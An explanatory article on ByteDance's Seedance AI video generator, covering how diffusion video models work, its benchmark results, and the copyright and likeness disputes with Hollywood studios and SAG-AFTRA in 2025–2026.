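# ByteDance's effort to sell its Seedance video generator to Hollywood filmmakers

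## ByteDance, AI video and Hollywood before February 2026

Seedance is a family of AI models from the Chinese internet company ByteDance. The models generate short videos with sound from a written description, or from images, clips and recordings. In February 2026 a Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread across social media. Hollywood studios accused ByteDance of copyright infringement, and the actors' union also protested. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that ByteDance was still courting filmmakers, and that some were interested because the tool was cheap and its pictures looked real.

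### The company and its product names

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. Most people outside China know it for the video app TikTok, whose Chinese counterpart is Douyin. The company is private, with about 120,000 employees and an estimated $186 billion of revenue in 2025. In January 2026, ByteDance moved TikTok's US business into a joint venture with outside investors, under a US law that required it to give up control of the app in the country or face a ban. ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake in the joint venture, which does not include Seedance.

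Several parts of ByteDance make or sell the model, and a filmmaker may meet it under any of these names:

| Name | What it is | Whom it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | The research team, dating from 2023, that builds the models | Other parts of ByteDance |
| Volcano Engine | A cloud computing business | Companies in China |
| BytePlus | Its counterpart abroad, dating from 2021 | Companies outside China |
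| Jimeng | An app for generating images and video | The public in China |
| Dreamina | The international counterpart of Jimeng | The public elsewhere |
| CapCut | A video editor for beginners, with Seedance among its tools | The public, in many countries |

Volcano Engine and BytePlus sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Customers usually pay by use.

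### How noise becomes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which means that at bottom they are networks for removing noise.

Training starts from real clips with captions. An encoder squeezes each clip into a much smaller block of numbers, since working on raw pixels would cost too much. The training software then mixes this block, z, with random noise, ε:

noisy block = a × z + b × ε

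As the noise gets heavier, a shrinks and b grows. The network receives the noisy block, the noise level and the caption, and has to estimate ε. The software measures the error, adjusts the network slightly and moves on to another clip. After many rounds, the network can estimate fairly well which part of a noisy video of a dog on a beach is noise.

Making a new clip runs the process in the other direction:

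1. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that the network can use.
2. The software fills a block, with dimensions for height, width and time, with pure random noise. There is no hidden video underneath.
3. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The software exaggerates the difference: estimate = without + w × (with − without). A larger w makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, though too large a value makes it look unnatural.
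4. The software removes part of the estimated noise and repeats the third step, often dozens of times. Rough layout tends to appear first and fine detail later.
5. A decoder expands the finished block into frames.

A reference input is an image, clip or sound whose character, movement, style or voice the user wants to keep. It guides the estimates much as the prompt does.

A conventional animator builds a digital figure once and then poses it, so its nose is the same in every shot. A diffusion model stores no such figure and has to generate the same nose again in each of the 360 frames of a 15-second clip (at 24 frames a second). Many models handle this with a transformer, a network that compares each small patch of the video with other patches, including those from other moments. If it compares all of them, a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, which is one reason generators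 make short clips. Users then join the clips together. Because each clip starts from fresh noise, this makes character consistency, meaning that a character keeps the same face, body and clothes from shot to shot, even harder to achieve. Earlier systems often failed to keep appearances and scene layouts steady past about 16 seconds.

The motion in a generated video can be wrong even when every frame looks fine. The network learns how pictures usually change over time, but it has no built-in information about a body's weight or how far an elbow can bend. When researchers tested ten video generators in 2025, all ten averaged below 0.60 out of 1 in each of twelve categories of physical law. Fistfights are hard to generate because two bodies are moving quickly and touching.

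Sound has to be timed to the pictures, because viewers notice when speech or the noise of a punch is even a few frames out of sync. A separate model can add a soundtrack afterwards, but it has to fit the sound to finished pictures. A model that generates both together can fit each to the other, if it was trained on clips in which they match. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, stood out at the time for its audio.

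### Output, training and likeness

The objections to Seedance run together three complaints that rest on different law.

An output claim concerns what the model generates, such as a famous character that a user asked for. US copyright covers sufficiently distinctive characters as well as whole films, so a brand-new scene can still infringe. It is difficult to decide who made the copy. If the AI company did, the infringement is direct. If the user did, the studio has to argue secondary infringement, under which a company is liable for what its customers do. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* discusses an earlier claim of this kind, in which Disney and Universal sued Sony for contributory infringement over its Betamax video recorder. The studios lost in the Supreme Court in 1984 because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the same court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing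 company that had encouraged its users to infringe.

In a training claim, the copyright holder alleges that the developer copied protected works without permission to build the model. The usual defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. In *The Mouse and the Model*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) thought courts very likely to accept that defence where a model learns from its training data without reproducing it, and he cited two recent rulings on language models and books. The defence fits video generators less well because of what Sag calls the "Snoopy problem": a well-known character appears in so many different training pictures that the model can learn the character itself, even if it memorises no single picture. Sag told Fortune (2025) that the dividing line would be whether models reproduce substantial portions of their training works in everyday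 operation. On that view, the two copyright claims are hard to separate, because a model that readily draws Snoopy also weakens its maker's defence of the training.

Each claim has a practical drawback for the studios. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* noted that outputs differ from the originals and from one another, so plaintiffs would probably have to argue each infringement separately. The lawyer Randall McCarthy also argued there that a user may rework what the machine produces, and that nobody infringes "before you're done painting". This defence is better suited to the user than to a company that has already delivered a recognisable Batman. A training claim can cover a whole library at once. The AI company Anthropic, facing potential liability of more than $1 trillion, settled with book authors for $1.5 billion. But that settlement covered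 books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, so it offers little guidance on training on lawfully acquired films.

A likeness complaint concerns a real person's recognisable face, body or voice. In the United States it rests mainly on state law, and the right belongs to the person, not the studio that made the film. A generated video of two famous actors fighting can therefore violate their rights without copying a frame of any movie. A studio's permission to use its characters also does not necessarily allow anyone to use the faces of the actors who played them.

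The Motion Picture Association (MPA) and the union SAG-AFTRA spoke for most of the objectors. The MPA is the major US studios' trade association, which lobbies governments and fights piracy for them. Its members in early 2026 were Disney, Universal, Warner Bros., Paramount, Sony, Netflix and Amazon's film and television business. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 screen actors and other performers. The union and the studios had been opponents in 2023, when SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days, partly over digital copies of actors, and won rules on consent and payment for those copies.

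### Lawsuits, Sora 2 and a licence

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the US maker of a popular image generator, on 11 June 2025. Writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, called it the first case that major Hollywood studios had brought against a generative AI company. The studios alleged direct and secondary copyright infringement, and one of their examples was the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. filed its own suit later that year. Judge John Kronstadt consolidated the two cases for all purposes, including trial, in an order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers’ suit v. Midjourney* (2025).

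On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge in the case approved terms requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the images and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). A named person must swear that nothing is missing. Midjourney is also trying to remove the contributory infringement claim, citing a recent Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox. The lawyer Avery Williams, in *AI Litigation Tracker*, observed that many plaintiffs in AI cases had dropped their secondary infringement claims after that decision. Disney has kept its claim, replying that it could rest on inducement, meaning that Midjourney encouraged users to infringe.

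The suit against MiniMax is the closer parallel to ByteDance's position because MiniMax is also a Chinese company that sells a video generator to Americans. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September 2025, when the Shanghai startup was worth about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). MiniMax marketed its generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' own superheroes in its advertisements. Before suing, the studios sent a letter demanding that MiniMax stop, but it continued.

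On 22 May 2026 the court refused MiniMax's request to dismiss the case, for reasons set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). MiniMax had argued that US courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the court found that its application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough, at this stage, to show a sufficient connection with the country. The court also found that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training and in the "near perfect likenesses" of copyrighted fictional characters that Hailuo produced. The advertising supported the claim of secondary infringement because it amounted to an active step to encourage infringement. The ruling does not decide whether MiniMax infringed, since on a motion to dismiss a judge considers only whether the studios' allegations, if true, would make a case.

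Some of the studios' evidence came from their own lawyers, who had typed in prompts and kept the results. By the summer of 2026, the court had not ruled on the merits, and MiniMax was pressing counterclaims based on such testing. It argued that Disney had accepted Hailuo's terms of use when it tested the service, and so had either broken that contract or agreed to cover MiniMax's losses. Disney largely denied that there was any contract. Williams had not seen MiniMax's argument in another copyright case.

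OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set off a different dispute with Sora 2, a video model and social app that it released on 30 September 2025. Sora 2 allowed copyrighted characters by default, and owners who objected had to tell OpenAI. Studios thought OpenAI should have to get permission first. Within days OpenAI promised them "more granular control", but on 6 October the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. OpenAI did require consent from living people, but users still generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. Later that October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, expressing regret and promising stronger protection. Sora 2 initially gave dead people less protection than the living. The families of Robin Williams and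 others objected to videos of their relatives, and OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let estates opt out.

On 11 December 2025 Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars to Sora for three years. Disney+ was to show a selection of users' videos. Sag said actors' likenesses were "off the table". A licence like this makes the outputs lawful whether or not the training was fair use, so Fortune could present the deal as a way around that unsettled question. Sag also thought the deal was "very bad" for Midjourney, because Disney could now point to a competitor that had agreed to terms.

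The deal suggests that Disney objected less to AI-generated Disney characters than to having no say in them and not being paid for them. The Writers Guild of America saw the agreement as approving the theft of its members' work, and SAG-AFTRA said it would closely watch how the companies carried it out. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, and its partnership with Disney also ended.

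## Seedance 2.0: what the model could do and how it was tested

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026, eight months after the first version. The company's Seed team built the first version to make silent clips from text or a single picture, then added sound generation and support for a user's own images, clips and recordings in 2.0. Most of the detailed test scores come from ByteDance. Public votes and academic tests also placed the model among the best available that spring, but with a smaller lead than ByteDance's figures suggest.

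### Cuts, speed and sound

The Seed team described the first model in a technical report, *Seedance 1.0* (2025). One prompt could produce several shots in a row. In the team's example, a woman in a red dress cries outside a bar, the view cuts to the cigarette ends and empty bottles at her feet, and then a man in a suit walks up and pats her on the shoulder. To make this possible, the team trained the model on clips of up to 12 seconds and left in any cuts, so the footage contained many people who looked the same before and after a cut. Each shot had its own caption, and position codes kept captions and pictures in order.

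The report is fairly open about how the model saves computing. Its encoder shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width. At each remaining point it stores 48 numbers, where a pixel has 3 colour values:

compressed size ÷ original size = 48 ÷ (3 × 4 × 16 × 16) = 1/64

Comparing patches also takes a lot of computation. After compression, a five-second clip at 480p and 24 frames a second has about 30 time steps of roughly 1,600 patches each, or 48,000 patches. Comparing every patch with every other would take about 2.3 billion comparisons. Some layers of Seedance 1.0 compare patches only within the same time step, which takes about 77 million. Other layers compare small regions of the picture across time. The main network works at 480p, and a second network enlarges the result to 720p or 1080p and fills in detail.

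The team also used distillation, training a network to reach in a few denoising steps the result that a slower one reaches in many. Together with other optimizations, this made generation about ten times as fast. A 5-second clip at 1080p took 41.4 seconds to generate on an Nvidia L20, a data-centre chip.

Seedance 1.5 Pro added sound in December 2025. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a model with two branches, one for picture and one for sound, connected by a module that lets each influence the other. The Seed team chose training footage partly for how well its sound and picture matched, and reported accurate lip movements in several languages and in Chinese dialects such as Sichuanese and Cantonese. In testing, the team noticed that several leading models used slow motion, which hides unstable movement but makes a scene lifeless, so it put new emphasis on "vividness" in its tests.

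Version 2.0 is a single model that accepts text, images, video and audio, and generates the picture and stereo sound together. The third report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), describes the design only as "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale". ByteDance's launch announcement also called it "sparse", a term for networks that skip part of the calculation, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The article lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

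### Training footage and human preferences

The missing information about training data is directly relevant to the training claim. *Seedance 1.0*, the report on the first model, says the team took video from "public and licensed repositories" and gave priority to ethical and legal sourcing, but it doesn't name the repositories. "Public" may mean only that anyone can watch a video, which does not make it free to copy. The report also mentions "compliance prescreening" of incoming footage without explaining what that covered.

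The team cropped frames to remove logos, watermarks and subtitles, an ordinary precaution because a model trained on watermarked clips may generate watermarks. The cropping shows that some of the footage came from branded or subtitled videos, but not whether any of them were Hollywood films. Other software discarded blurry, shaky, static and near-duplicate clips, screened out pornography and explicit violence, and made rare subjects appear more often in training.

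After the main training, people compared groups of the model's videos on one quality at a time, such as motion. They picked the best and worst video in each group, provided the best was no worse than the other in other respects. The team used these choices to build three reward models, networks that predict how much people will like a video. One scored how well a clip matched its text prompt and whether bodies and objects stayed intact. Another scored motion, and the third scored beauty from still frames. The team then trained the video generator to raise the combined score. Seedance 1.5 Pro went through similar training, with sound among the qualities scored.

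This method gives a model the qualities its maker asks people to judge, and ByteDance's later tests score much the same qualities. A high score is evidence that experts liked the clips, but it is weaker evidence about anything the raters did not consider, such as whether a character looks the same an hour into a film.

### Working with reference inputs

At release, Seedance 2.0 generated clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, lower than the 1080p the first version had offered. A user could supply up to nine images, three video clips and three sound recordings.

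The reference inputs make the model useful for a story with recurring characters. The first report explains the simplest case, a starting image. The software places the clean picture alongside the noisy block and adds a mask marking which frames the user has supplied, and the network fills in the others. But if a single picture shows a woman from the front, the network has to generate the back of her head, and may generate it differently in the next clip. ByteDance has not explained how version 2.0 combines many references, but its test scores give a fair idea of which uses work.

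Suppose a filmmaker wants an old lighthouse keeper in a yellow coat to climb a staircase and speak. The filmmaker uses an image generator to make front, profile and full-length pictures of her. (Using an invented person avoids the block on real faces that ByteDance later put into CapCut.) A fourth picture shows the staircase. The prompt might read, "@Image1, @Image2 and @Image3 show the same woman. She climbs the stairs in @Image4 and stops at the window."

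*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight generators, uses labels of this kind in its test prompts. The prompt's first sentence is meant to prevent a common failure in such systems, which is to turn several views of one person into several people. ByteDance's raters gave Seedance 2.80 out of 3 for carrying out tasks with a character's picture, and 3.18 out of 5 for how closely the result matched the picture.

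The keeper's voice is harder to reproduce. When the model was given a picture and a voice recording together, the scores fell to 2.29 out of 3 and 2.37 out of 5. A video clip of the character worked better than stills, scoring 2.95 out of 3 and 3.35 out of 5. So once the filmmaker has one good shot of the keeper, that shot is probably the best reference for the next one.

The filmmaker now wants the scene to go on after she reaches the window. One option is continuation, in which the model generates what happens next as a new shot. Seedance scored 2.88 out of 3 for this, though colours could shift and characters could vanish or appear twice. ByteDance found no competitor that offered continuation. The other option is extension, which keeps the same shot running. Seedance scored only 1.93 for extension, and fewer than a third of its attempts got full marks. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2.78 but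 could extend only clips it had made itself. On these figures, the filmmaker would do better to cut to a new shot, perhaps of the keeper's hand on the window latch, than to extend the old one.

Seedance can also edit a finished clip. If the director decides that the coat should be red, the filmmaker uploads the clip, with a picture of a red coat if there is one, and asks for only that change. Seedance scored 2.20 out of 3 for carrying out edits, slightly behind Kling O1, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which scored 2.29. Seedance scored highest for leaving the rest of the clip unchanged, with 3.75 out of 5 against 3.09 for the next best model. All the models sometimes ignored an edit or changed something without being asked, so the filmmaker would still have to check the whole clip.

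### ByteDance's own test

These scores come from SeedVideoBench 2.0, which ByteDance developed with people from the media industry. It covers video made from text, a starting image and references. Evaluators from advertising and game production rated subjective qualities such as storytelling and beauty, and the expert review was blind. Software scored more mechanical qualities, such as the stability of motion. Most scores use a scale of 1 to 5.

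For video made from text, the average scores were:

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Timing of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

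Seedance 1.5 had scored 2.39 for motion, below all three rivals, so ByteDance went from last to first in this group with one new version.

ByteDance counts a clip as usable if it scores at least 3, and as satisfying if it scores at least 4. For motion, 97.55 percent of Seedance 2.0's clips were usable, but only 67.18 percent were satisfying, and about a tenth scored 5. Kling 3.0 trailed by about 15 points on usable clips, at 82.82 percent, and by about 39 points on satisfying ones, at 28.22 percent.

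In 51.23 percent of cases, raters were satisfied with how well Seedance followed the prompt. ByteDance did not publish the share of clips that satisfied them on both motion and prompt, but based on the two separate figures it must be between 18 and 51 percent. When Seedance started from an image, as it would for a filmmaker with a storyboard, the share of clips with satisfactory motion fell to 43.88 percent, still far above Kling 3.0's 12 percent. Seedance's lead was especially large in fight scenes with visual effects, where it scored 3.63 for motion and Kling 3.0 scored 2.25.

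ByteDance did not state how many prompts or raters it used. It probably tested 326 text-to-video clips, because all of Seedance's percentages for picture quality correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 326 (97.55 percent is 318 of 326). With a sample of that size, the gap between 67 and 28 percent is too large to be due to chance. The scores for narrower skills are less certain because the clips were divided among 30 categories, with about 11 in each.

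A more serious problem is that ByteDance wrote the test, chose the raters and entered its own model. Four of the 17 sound categories cover Chinese speech or performance, including dialects and opera, where a Chinese developer could expect to do well. Even Seedance 1.5 beat all three rivals on sound quality. But Seedance 2.0 also beat Kling 3.0 on sound quality in the English category, by 4.17 to 3.17, so language does not account for the whole lead.

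The report also includes some results unflattering to Seedance. When the models had to start from a given picture and copy a movement from a clip, Kling's model preserved the picture much better, scoring 4.31 to Seedance's 2.71. ByteDance noted that the motion in Kling's videos tended to be weaker.

The team listed more accurate results for "well-known IP references" among Seedance's advantages in editing, which is relevant to the output claim. IP stands for intellectual property and would normally include famous characters. The team did not name the characters or say whether it had permission to use them. The report includes a leaderboard from 8 April 2026, so ByteDance was presenting this as a strength two months after the studios began to object.

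### Blind votes on Arena

Arena, a site that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley created, shows visitors two videos from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into a rating similar to the Elo system in chess. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video list with 1450 points, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1371. The standard Elo formula turns that 79-point lead into a chance of winning:

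1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−79/400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.635) ≈ 0.61

Seedance should therefore win about 61 percent of its pairings with Veo. Arena gave margins of error of 15 points for Seedance and 16 for Veo. If both errors shifted the gap between them in the same direction, the figure could be as low as 57 percent or as high as 65. For video made from a starting image, Seedance led the second-place Grok model by 29 points, enough to win about 54 percent of their pairings.

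Seedance clearly ranked first on Arena, but by a modest margin. The result is better evidence of what the public likes than ByteDance's own test, because ByteDance chose neither the prompts nor the voters. Seedance won at 720p against a version of Veo running at 1080p, so higher resolution does not explain its win. Arena still labelled Seedance's scores preliminary. Its text-to-video score was based on 2,702 votes, compared with tens of thousands for some older models.

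Seedance's lead soon narrowed. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported later that spring that Seedance had 1,460 points in text-to-video and HappyHorse-1.0, a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 1,444. A model with a 16-point lead wins about 52 percent of pairings. On Artificial Analysis, another site that ranks models by blind votes, HappyHorse led three of the four video categories, and Seedance kept first place only in generating video with sound from a starting image.

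### Tests by outside researchers

Academic researchers tested Seedance 2.0 on longer and more complicated instructions than most Arena visitors probably try. Several worked with ByteDance's competitors, which makes their favourable results more convincing.

*MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 systems on 286 scripts with 2 to 15 shots each. The research team included staff of Alibaba, which makes two of Seedance's competitors, HappyHorse and Wan. The team wrote the scripts, which specified details such as camera angles, dialogue and the position of people in the frame. Software measured some qualities directly, and a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, answered questions about others. The researchers averaged the results and lowered the total if a video had too few shots.

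Seedance came first with 75.92 out of 100. LTX-2.3, an open model, came second with 72.63, ahead of Wan 2.7 (72.26), Kling 3.0 (72.25) and Sora 2 (71.19). The researchers gave LTX-2.3 a generated picture to start each shot and then joined the shots together. Its result suggests that careful preparation can make up for much of the difference between a free model and the best commercial ones.

Seedance scored nearly as well on scripts of 11 to 15 shots (76.0) as on scripts of up to four (77.7). It was the best of the commercial systems at placing people and objects where the script specified. Kling was better at keeping appearances consistent and following camera instructions, and every other commercial system except Sora 2 was better at keeping each speaker's voice consistent.

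Dialogue was poor across the systems tested. Wrong, missing or added words equaled 54 percent of the scripted word count for Seedance and 49 percent for Wan, the best commercial system on this measure. The transcription software may have caused some of those errors. Wei and colleagues also saw Seedance misspell on-screen text and confuse left and right hands.

Seedance also ranked first overall in the reference test by Zhang and colleagues, whose group included members of the Kling team. Each system received three reference pictures per sample. Seedance was best at matching people to the right roles and actions, while Kling 3.0 scored slightly higher on overall resemblance to the pictures, 0.616 to 0.610. All the systems became less accurate as the combinations of people and objects became more complex.

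Seedance's safety filter rejected some requests, leaving 282 of 300 samples, and the researchers based the overall ranking only on requests for which every system had produced a video. They also sometimes saw damage to real people's faces in Seedance's output, and thought safety processing was probably the cause. Refusals and damaged faces are practical problems for a filmmaker working with real actors, whatever the cause. Google's newer Gemini-Omni did much better on lip-sync, scoring 4.53 to Seedance's 3.17, although models score higher on this measure when their characters face the camera and keep still.

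ByteDance admits to many of the same problems. *Seedance 2.0* lists small deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases, visual noise, distorted sound, and lip-sync errors when several people speak. It also lists room for improvement in keeping several characters consistent, reproducing text and making complicated edits. The lip-sync errors are a bigger handicap in feature films, where conversations between several people are common, than in advertisements with one speaker or none.

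### From 15 seconds to a feature film

A 90-minute film would need at least 360 clips of the maximum length, and none of these tests comes close to that. Most earlier tests used clips of 5 to 10 seconds, which reveal little about how faces, stories and the timing of sound deteriorate over longer periods. *LongAV-Compass* (2026) tests minute-long video for this reason, though that is still far shorter than a feature.

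Judging clips separately also misses errors between them. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how current generators handle people across cuts, using 1,000 sequences averaging about five shots. Attractive videos often had characters whose physical state reset between shots or whose mood changed abruptly. Others broke the rules that let viewers follow who is looking at whom. An editor can sometimes hide such a mistake by choosing another take, but another generated take may have a different one.

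The tests also do not measure how many attempts a finished scene takes, but ByteDance's figures allow a rough estimate. If 43.88 percent of clips made from a starting image have satisfying motion, and each attempt is independent, a filmmaker needs about 2.3 attempts per clip on average, or roughly 820 attempts for 360 clips. This estimate accounts only for motion, not for errors in the dialogue or changes in the color of the keeper's coat.

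## February and March 2026: the Pitt and Cruise clip and Hollywood's objections

On 11 February 2026 the Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second video on X of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Neither actor was involved. Robinson wrote that it was "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2". By 20 February the MPA, SAG-AFTRA and five studios had accused ByteDance of infringement, and the company had promised better safeguards without specifying them.

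### The rooftop fight

The clip looked expensive, with sweeping camera angles, choreographed stunts and crisp sound effects, according to The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026). In another version, which Robinson posted the same day and RTÉ reproduced, Pitt accuses Cruise of killing the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and Cruise replies that Epstein knew too much. Robinson, a 48-year-old director of science fiction, said in The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) that he made it "as a dumb joke", but he also thought that many people in the industry were ignoring what was coming. He asked why a Marvel production should spend seven months simulating a tidal wave when a prompt could generate something comparable in minutes.

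Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, responded on X: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from a Hollywood release. In an interview with The New York Times, he talked mostly about jobs, including his own, since a studio could have AI write a screenplay for less than he charges. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, called such services "averaging machines" and thought all of the many Seedance clips she had seen that week were garbage.

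Reese's prediction goes far beyond what the clip showed. The fight was convincing, but it lasted 15 seconds and didn't have to match any other scene.

There is also some doubt about how Robinson made the clip. Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, wrote on his website that Seedance's own site had green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same moves, used as the input for an anime-style fight. He also noticed convincing handheld camera movement, which video generators usually do badly, and punches that never land, as in a staged fight. Kotaku concluded that Robinson's claim was "probably still snake oil". The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video looks like another AI* also supported Peterson's account, but could not confirm that the footage was on the site, where links to further examples were broken.

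The matching choreography is Peterson's best evidence. The missed punches are much weaker evidence, because filmed fights in a model's training data would include many punches that miss. Robinson and Peterson could both be right, since a two-line prompt could have been accompanied by stunt footage and photographs of the actors as reference inputs. In March, The Times still reported that Robinson had typed two lines, and its account did not mention uploads.

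If Robinson did upload the fight, then Seedance put new faces and a new background on an existing performance, which is useful but much less alarming to someone in Reese's position. The actors' complaint would change little, since their faces are recognisable either way. The upload would matter for the claim about training, because a model must have learned Cruise's face in training to generate it from his name alone, but not if it was given his photograph.

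### Statements and letters, 12 to 20 February

ByteDance's official launch was on Thursday 12 February, though Robinson's post shows that some people already had access. The Motion Picture Association (2026) issued a statement the same day. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that in a single day Seedance had used US copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale", and that ByteDance had launched it without meaningful safeguards. He named no film or clip. (Press accounts differ on the date. Ortutay (2026), in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*, put the statement on a Tuesday, which would be before the launch.)

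On Friday 13 February, SAG-AFTRA backed the studios on copyright and added that Seedance made unauthorised use of "our members' voices and likenesses", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. Disney sent the first cease-and-desist letter that day, and four other studios sent theirs over the next five days. This table sorts the complaints by type. A dash means neither the published text nor press accounts mention such a claim.

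| Date | From | Output | Training | Likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | MPA (statement) | Use of US works on a "massive scale" | – | – |
| 13 February | SAG-AFTRA (statement) | Supports the studios | – | Members' voices and likenesses |
| 13 February | Disney | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin | Use of its works without payment | – |
| 14 February | Paramount | *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Star Trek*, *The Godfather* and others | "Self-evident" use without consent | – |
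| 17 February | Warner Bros. | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones* | Characters "pre-loaded" into the model | – |
| 17 February | Netflix | *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton*, *KPop Demon Hunters* | Use that is not fair use | – |
| 18 February | Sony | Close imitations of its works and characters | Demand to remove *Breaking Bad* and the *Spider-Verse* films | – |
| 20 February | MPA (letter) | Copies of members' characters on social media | Use of members' works without consent | – |

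The studios left objections about likeness to the union, since Cruise owns the right to his own face. The complaints in most of the letters that followed therefore do not apply to the clip that started the dispute, which shows two real men rather than anyone's copyrighted character.

Disney's outside lawyer, David Singer, accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of Disney characters and treating them as free clip art. His examples included clips that users had posted publicly. Two of Disney's earlier letters to AI companies had got results, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, changed how it used Disney's property after a letter in September 2025. Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated Disney videos after another letter that December.

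Gabriel Miller, Paramount's head of intellectual property, sent his letter on Saturday the 14th, according to MediaNews4U (2026). His complaint also covered Seedream, ByteDance's image generator, and cited trademark and unfair competition law, as Outlook India's *ByteDance Pledges Curbs On Seedance 2.0 After Paramount And Disney's Legal Threat* reported. Trademark law mainly protects buyers from confusion about who made or approved something, so Paramount could try to use it even where ByteDance had a good defence to the copyright claims. In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*, Miller inferred the training from the outputs and supported the claim only by calling it "self-evident".

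Netflix made the most specific accusations and was the first to threaten "immediate litigation". Its director of litigation, Mindy LeMoine, pointed to videos that reproduced costumes from *Bridgerton*, including a silver gown that matters to the plot. She also wrote that ByteDance had promoted such content with *Bridgerton* tags on its own social media accounts, including that of BytePlus, its cloud business outside China. She demanded that ByteDance stop generating the material, remove what was already out, identify all the infringements and cut off third parties' access, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*.

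LeMoine also addressed fair use in advance, arguing that copying works to build a competing commercial product is not fair use, especially when the product "regurgitates the original" (Business Insider, *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool*). The regurgitation point is the stronger half of her argument. Sag drew a similar line for fair use.

Sony's general counsel, Jill Ratner, concluded from the "complete lack of observable copyright guardrails at launch" that the infringement was wilful, according to ANI. Under US law, wilfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work infringed. Ratner was more careful about the clips, describing them as "reportedly generated by the model" in the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*.

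The MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on Friday 20 February, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* named five studios that had already sent their own. The MPA's letter brought in Universal and Amazon, the two members not reported to have done so.

### The claim that ByteDance built infringement in

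The MPA called Seedance's unauthorised use of copyrighted material a "feature, not a bug". Davies, in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, quoted enough of the letter to show how the argument runs:

1. ByteDance trained the model on the studios' films and series without consent.
2. That training was "a necessary first step" towards generating their characters.
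3. ByteDance then released the service without guardrails.
4. So ByteDance itself, and not only its users, reproduced and distributed the infringing videos.

The last step matters most in court because it would make the infringement direct, so the studios would not have to prove what ByteDance knew or intended. Warner Bros. had made much the same argument three days earlier, in a letter quoted in TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*. Its lawyer Wayne Smith wrote that users were "merely building on the foundation of infringement already laid by ByteDance".

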